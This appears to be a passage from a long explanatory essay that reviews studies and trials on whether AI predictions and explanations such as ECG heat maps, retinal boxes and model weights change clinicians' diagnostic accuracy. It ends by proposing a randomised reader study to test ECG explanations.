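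Lobodzinski and Piotrowicz conclude from usability studies that heat maps mostly reassure clinicians and seldom change how they manage patients. The ratings fit the claim about reassurance, but studies like that of Riek and colleagues didn't collect the treatment data needed to test the claim about patient management.

Clinicians' opinions of an explanation can also differ from its effect on them. One physician in the 2021 study said the highlighted segments weren't very helpful. Using the same display, the physician first said a beat didn't look normal, then saw that the network had called it normal, found reasons to agree and gave the wrong answer. Six other participants also talked themselves out of a correct first impression.

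## What explanations do to clinicians' decisions

The seven participants in the heartbeat study who abandoned a correct first impression had seen both a network's prediction and a highlighted part of the beat. Either could have misled them. To find out which, the researchers would have had to show other participants the same predictions without the highlights. Many studies of medical AI skip this step and compare only clinicians with and without the AI's help.

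In the case of the woman with the tachycardia, researchers could make three different comparisons:

| Comparison | Some doctors see | Others see | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI against AI | Her ECG | Her ECG and "VT, 90%" | Does the answer help? |
| AI against AI with explanation | "VT, 90%" | "VT, 90%, because V6 has reversed" | Does the reason add anything? |
| Right against wrong advice | "VT, 90%" when she has VT | "VT, 90%" when she has SWCT | Can doctors tell good advice from bad? |

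A study can test explanations by giving all the doctors the AI's answers but only some of them the explanations, then comparing how often each group accepts right and wrong answers. Comparing doctors with and without AI isn't enough, because the answers alone may account for any improvement. Useful explanations help doctors accept more right answers without accepting more wrong ones. The explanations in the invented example with 100 ECGs did not do this.

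### Nine physicians and a probability of VT

The experiment closest to the woman's case compares no AI with AI. Kashou, Noseworthy and colleagues (2022), in *Wide complex tachycardia discrimination tool improves physicians' diagnostic accuracy*, asked nine physicians to label 50 wide complex tachycardias as VT or SWCT on four consecutive days. Half were VT, and an electrophysiology study had confirmed every diagnosis. The material changed each day:

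| Day | What the physicians saw | Correct readings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tachycardia ECG | 68.7% |
| 2 | Tachycardia ECG and baseline ECG | 76.4% |
| 3 | Tachycardia ECG and the VT Prediction Model's probability | 84.2% |
| 4 | Both ECGs and the probability | 84.0% |

The probability helped more than the old ECG did. It was most useful for preventing the less dangerous mistake, calling an SWCT a VT. Each day included 225 readings of VTs and 225 of SWCTs. Judging by the published percentages, physicians mistook 68 SWCTs for VT on day 1 and 22 on day 3, while they missed 73 VTs on day 1 and 49 on day 3. Even with the probability, they missed more than a fifth of the VTs, the mistake that can lead to treatment with verapamil.

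The physicians saw a probability without a reason, so an explanation can't account for the gain on day 3. Day 4 is slightly more informative because they also saw the baseline ECG, where a doctor would look for the reason, such as a QRS complex that has changed direction. With it, the total went from 379 correct readings to 378. The baseline ECG may have added little because the model had already used it, or the physicians may have mostly followed the probability. In validation, the model classified 85.0% of tachycardias correctly, almost exactly the physicians' score with its help, but on different ECGs.

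The physicians all worked through the conditions in the same order, so practice or memory of the traces may account for some of the improvement. Washington University's *Wide Complex Tachycardia Discrimination Tool Improves Physician's Diagnostic Accuracy* reports that the probability also made them more confident. That helps only when the probability favors the correct diagnosis, and a comparison between days doesn't show how the physicians handled misleading probabilities.

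The physicians worked with the same rhythm and model as the woman's doctor would, but under much easier conditions. They had no patient in front of them, VT was as common as SWCT, and they received the model's probability without having to enter measurements into the Mayo Clinic's web calculator.

### Alerts in working hospitals

Trials in real hospitals also compare AI with no AI, but they are still rare. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, a systematic review, includes only 11 trials, about half of them on ECGs. The displays clinicians saw in such trials matter as much as the results, because most gave little explanation for the AI's output.

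Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Integration of an AI-Based ECG Interpretation System in the Emergency Department*, studied 1,524 patients at an emergency department in Busan, South Korea. Staff alternated between days when they read ECGs as usual and days when they also saw the output of a commercial program called ECG Buddy, which gave a rhythm label, alerts for possible heart attacks and risk scores within seconds of the recording. Patients who needed a blocked artery reopened waited an average of 40.0 minutes from arrival on the AI days and 47.3 minutes on the other days. The gap was wider for patients with atypical symptoms such as stomach pain or dizziness, who waited 42.3 minutes on the AI days and 57.1 on the others.

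AI days also had a smaller share of women (48.3% against 63.1%), patients with fewer other illnesses, and a larger share of patients in the most urgent triage category (43.5% against 36.7%). Staff tend to treat urgent patients faster with or without AI. Choi, Kim and colleagues adjusted statistically for such differences, but they did not randomise the days, and they acknowledge that some bias may remain.

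The paper's accuracy figures compare the program alone with physicians alone, on 118 ECGs recorded on days when staff could not see the program's output, so they don't show how accurate physicians are when they use AI. The program detected 58 of 60 heart attacks with ST elevation and raised 14 false alarms, while physicians detected 41 and raised nine. The paper sometimes mislabels the program's result as "AI-assisted interpretation". The published p-values also don't match the counts. The evidence for a difference in detection is much stronger than the stated 0.027 suggests, and the evidence for a difference in false alarms is weaker than the stated 0.018 suggests.

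*Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021) describes the EAGLE trial, which tested a neural network that screens ECGs for a low ejection fraction. Researchers randomly assigned 120 American primary care teams to receive the network's results or provide usual care, and followed 22,641 adults. Within 90 days, doctors had newly diagnosed a low ejection fraction, defined as 50% or less, in 2.1% of patients in the AI group and 1.6% in the usual-care group.

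*Clinical trial design data for electrocardiogram artificial intelligence-guided screening* (Yao, McCoy and colleagues, 2019) includes the materials that clinicians were due to receive. A negative report required no action. A positive report suggested ordering an echocardiogram, and the clinician was notified of it by email. According to *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* (Barry, Zhu and colleagues, 2022), the report included a short description of the algorithm and a phone number for questions. Clinicians received reminders if they neither ordered the test nor explained why not.

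Even so, only 49.6% of the patients with a positive result had an echocardiogram, compared with 38.1% of similar patients whose clinicians received no alert. Barry and colleagues interviewed 29 of the clinicians and found they had rarely opened the report after getting the email, so the report's description of the algorithm can't have influenced many decisions. They ignored alerts mostly for reasons specific to the patient, such as known heart disease or, in one case, end-stage liver failure. Skipping the echocardiogram in such cases may be right even if the algorithm's result is correct.

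Some clinicians missed having an explanation when they talked to patients. They found it awkward to ring a patient without warning and suggest heart failure "because a computer said so". A reason would have helped with that conversation, whether or not it changed their own decision.

*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a later trial of AI alerts for low ejection fraction on hospital wards. Bollmann and colleagues compare this trial with EAGLE. The ward alerts led mainly to more consultations with cardiologists, and echocardiograms found more disease without becoming more frequent. The same kind of alert can therefore change care in different ways, depending on what staff can easily do next. Bollmann and colleagues add that neither trial could show whether patients were better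 off.

The trial with the most striking result gave physicians the least information. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, studied 15,965 patients in Taiwan under the care of 39 physicians. The network used the ECG to estimate each patient's risk of death, and when the score exceeded a threshold, the physician received a text message. According to Iapoce (2024), in *AI-Enabled Electrocardiogram Alert Intervention Reduces All-Cause Mortality*, the message warned of a high risk of mortality and said, "Please intensively attend to the patient's conditions." It linked to the ECG and the prediction but gave no reason for the warning.

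Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% in the control group. That is a 17% lower rate of death, although the data are compatible with anything from 1% to 30%. High-risk patients in the alert group received more intensive care, which probably explains part of the difference, but Lin, Liu and colleagues say they have not established how the alert worked. In a secondary result, 0.2% of high-risk patients in the alert group died of heart disease, compared with 2.4% in the control group. This is hard to believe at face value, because so large a difference probably depends on very few deaths. Several of the researchers may profit from sales of the algorithm.

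It is unclear what reason the message could have given, because a high score also predicted deaths from cancer and sepsis among control patients. Naming an ECG feature might have focused the physician on the heart when the patient was in danger from something else, whereas a general warning prompted them to examine the patient.

Choi, Seyam and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection*, describe ARISE, a similar trial of heart-attack alerts. The trial enrolled 43,234 people, and the alerts shortened the time to treatment, but the main analysis used only 137 emergency patients at one hospital.

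These trials apply only partly to the woman's case. They show that busy clinicians will, at least sometimes, act on an unexplained alert. But the alerts worked by drawing attention to patients whom doctors might otherwise have overlooked. The woman already has her doctor's full attention, and the doctor needs help choosing between two diagnoses with different treatments. A wrong alert for a low ejection fraction usually leads to an unnecessary ultrasound scan, while a wrong answer of "SWCT" could kill the woman.

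### Experts who reject good advice

Doctors don't always accept a program's right answers, so an explanation could help with those as well as with the wrong ones. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026) shows this for a program that detects a narrowed heart valve. Five American cardiologists read 200 echocardiograms with and without its advice. The program flagged all 100 severe cases and 18 of the 50 moderate ones. The cardiologists detected 79.4% of the severe cases without help and 83.8% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. They read 24% faster with the program, and none of them consistently accepted its advice.

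The researchers, one of whom works for the program's maker, suspect that long-established habits are to blame and recommend training and more explainability. Explanations might solve the problem, but the trial did not test this because no group received them. The cardiologists might also have had good reason for caution, since they had no experience with the program and its flags on moderate cases would have looked to them like errors.

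A tool that can write out its reasons doesn't guarantee better decisions either. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review, describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through diagnostic cases. Those who could consult a large language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only conventional resources. This trial too compared AI with no AI, so the effect of the model's reasons can't be separated from the effects of its answers and the physicians' skill in questioning it.

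### Adding a reason to the answer

Few ECG experiments isolate the effect of explanations. In *Rams, hounds and white boxes* (2023), Cabitza and colleagues analysed the decisions of 44 ECG readers, apparently the same people whose trust they had measured in Siena, and of 12 radiologists who read knee scans. AI support helped, but explanations could have no effect or even a harmful one, which the researchers call a "white-box paradox". Readers also did better when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own, which complicates the common advice to have doctors decide first. The study used only 20 ECGs and a simulated AI, so it can't show whether a good explanation would have helped.

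The study with the clearest design comes from eye care. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested a network that looks for early diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. The network scores small patches of a photograph separately and averages the scores, so the patches it marks are the ones that raised the result. Six ophthalmologists judged 60 photographs in each of three conditions: without AI, with the network's answer and confidence, and with the answer, confidence and up to 12 boxes around the most suspicious patches.

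| | No AI | AI answer | AI answer and boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all photographs | 61.1% | 75.8% | 78.6% |
| Correct, healthy eyes | 56.7% | 84.2% | 81.7% |
| Correct, mild disease | 48.3% | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Time per photograph | 15.2 s | 15.9 s | 11.7 s |

The model's answer gave most of the gain in accuracy, and the boxes added about ten correct readings in 360. The boxes seem to have helped most with mild disease, where the signs are hard to find, but with 120 readings in each condition the extra improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.13). The time saving is more certain. An ophthalmologist who knows where to look can apparently confirm a tiny bleed much faster than one who has to search the whole retina.

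The experiment was designed so that the network was wrong on a quarter of the photographs. On those, neither the network's answer nor the boxes significantly changed readers' accuracy, and Djoumessi and colleagues conclude that the network's errors did not harm readers' decisions. But with 90 such readings in each condition, the experiment was too small to rule out harm. The boxes also made readers faster on these photographs without making them more accurate. The shorter times could come from faster checking, which would be welcome, or from less checking.

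Djoumessi and colleagues report that the boxes further raised accuracy on photographs the network had judged correctly, with p < 0.0001. This is difficult to reconcile with the other published results, because the boxes added ten correct readings overall and made almost no difference where the network was wrong. The gain on correctly judged photographs is therefore too small to support that p-value.

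This is the best evidence that a faithful explanation can help when it points to a sign doctors can check, and it favours polarity over heat maps. A doctor can see a reversal in V6 as easily as an ophthalmologist can see a bleed inside a box, and saving four seconds would matter in an emergency. But a retinal bleed is itself a sign of the disease, whereas a reversed QRS complex also occurs in some SWCTs. Three of the six readers were also among the researchers, who had an interest in the method and knew how it worked.

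Intensive care is closer to the woman's situation, because the doctor has to choose a treatment. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to set doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis. Each doctor worked through 16 cases, which came with either no advice, what other doctors had prescribed, an AI's suggested dose, or the AI's suggestion with a simple explanation of which patient features mattered.

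In an experiment on prescribing for sepsis, the AI's suggestion shifted the doses that doctors chose, but adding an explanation did not shift them any further. How useful a doctor said the explanation was had no relation to how much it influenced that doctor's prescriptions, which is a direct reason to doubt the ratings of ECG displays. The same could well be true of a list such as "QRS duration, V6 polarity, T-wave axis" beside a probability of VT. However, the experiment measured influence, and most patients with sepsis have no agreed correct dose, so it can't show whether the explanation made the doctors better at judging the advice. The doctors were also working on written cases rather than treating deteriorating patients.

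### Explanations of wrong answers

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a biased model. The 457 participants were American hospital clinicians, including physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read short cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the predictions they saw came from an ordinary model, and others from deliberately biased models, such as one that leaned towards pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the clinicians to see heat maps on the chest X-rays along with the predictions.

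| Advice | Accuracy without heat maps | Accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Ordinary model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The row without advice shows the average for all the clinicians. The biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, nearly four times as much as the ordinary ones raised it. Heat maps recovered about two of those points, but this could be chance, since the true effect could plausibly be anything from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The maps should have revealed the bias, because they coloured parts of the X-ray unrelated to pneumonia, such as bone. About two thirds of the clinicians had not known that an AI model could be biased in this way, so many of them may not have known what to look for.

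Heat maps on an ECG would probably be even less likely to alert doctors to a model's errors than heat maps on a chest X-ray, since colour over a QRS complex rarely looks as wrong as colour over a collarbone. The cases in the experiment also had no time limit, so errors should have been easier to notice than they would be while treating a patient with a pulse of 160.

A simple model might do better than a heat map, since the doctor can see the whole calculation. The most direct test of that idea comes from outside medicine. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its weights or only its prediction. The models were otherwise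 equivalent, so any difference in people's behaviour came from the display.

Participants who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at working out what it would predict, as supporters of readable models expect, but they didn't make better use of its predictions. They followed the simple, visible model no more closely than the other models. For unusual apartments, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms, the model's price was far off, and participants who could see the weights were worse at noticing and correcting the error. The researchers suspect that the extra information overloaded them.

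This bears on the claim that clinicians will catch a simple model's errors. The 81-year-old man whose electrodes were probably swapped is the ECG equivalent of the odd apartment. A doctor busy following a sum of weighted leads might miss the mismatch between limb and chest leads that they would see by simply looking at the two traces.

It is uncertain how well the result transfers to clinicians. The participants weren't estate agents, and most had little knowledge with which to judge the model's price, while a cardiologist knows a lot about QRS complexes. That expertise could make the weights easier to absorb and an odd input easier to spot. A junior doctor on a night shift is more like the participants, and time pressure would make any overload worse. The experiment also isn't evidence against a display that shows one fact, such as "V6 has reversed", without the weights.

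Studies of trust report more favourable results than studies of decisions. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) found only ten eligible studies for their review, *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI Applications in Health Care*. Most suggested that explanations can raise trust, while complicated or contradictory ones can lower it. The reviewers warn that higher trust is not a benefit in itself, because the AI may be wrong. In Jabbour's experiment, for example, clinicians lost the most accuracy by accepting advice they should have rejected.

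### A trial for ECG explanations

Bhardwaj and colleagues wrote in a June 2026 letter that the effect of ECG explanations on clinical decisions is largely unexplored. They distinguish evidence about how accurate the predictions are, how faithful the explanations are, and how the explanations affect decisions. Arends and colleagues had addressed faithfulness, and Bhardwaj and colleagues propose a way to study the effect on decisions.

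Its main proposal is a randomised reader study in which only some clinicians see explanations with the AI's predictions. The study would compare accuracy, confidence calibration (how well readers' certainty matches their results) and the error override rate, which is how often readers reject the AI's answer when it is wrong. The override rate would show the loss of judgement in the invented example, which accuracy alone would miss. Calibration matters because a heat map might make a doctor more confident in a diagnosis without changing it, and a more confident doctor may treat sooner and order fewer tests. Bhardwaj and colleagues also suggest testing explanations in routine work, by showing them in only some cases, to see whether they influence decisions to admit a patient, investigate further or step up treatment. They want journals to distinguish explanations that have passed technical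 tests from those that have improved decisions.

The override rate is the hardest of these outcomes to measure well. Suppose doctors who see no explanation accept half of the AI's wrong answers, and researchers want a good chance of detecting a fall to 35% among doctors who see one. The usual formula gives about 170 readings of wrong answers in each group. If the AI is wrong on one ECG in ten, that means about 1,700 readings per group, or 85 doctors who read 20 ECGs each. Readings by the same doctor tend to resemble one another, so the number needed would be higher. The experiment with similar beats had 14 participants in all.

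Researchers could make the trial smaller by planting more errors. If the AI were wrong half the time, 340 readings per group would be enough. But, as in the Czech experiment with planted errors, the results would be weak evidence about a program that rarely fails. A compromise of one error in four, as in the retinopathy study, would need about 680 readings per group.

Such a trial would also need conditions like the woman's to apply to her. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that a mathematically sound explanation may still be of little use to someone with no time to study it. The trial would be closer to her case if it set a time limit of about a minute, sometimes left out the old ECG, and included readers from emergency medicine as well as cardiology. The planted errors would have to include VTs that use the normal fibres and SWCTs with a reversed lead, because in those patients a true statement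 about polarity supports the wrong diagnosis.

A third group could see a sham explanation, such as a heat map coloured only by the height of the trace, like the control that Gumpfer and colleagues used. If doctors accepted as many answers with sham maps as with real ones, the real maps would be influencing them by persuasion rather than by what they reveal about the network. Ethics committees would probably allow this with stored ECGs, because no patient's treatment would depend on the answer, and the researchers could tell the doctors afterwards which maps were fake.
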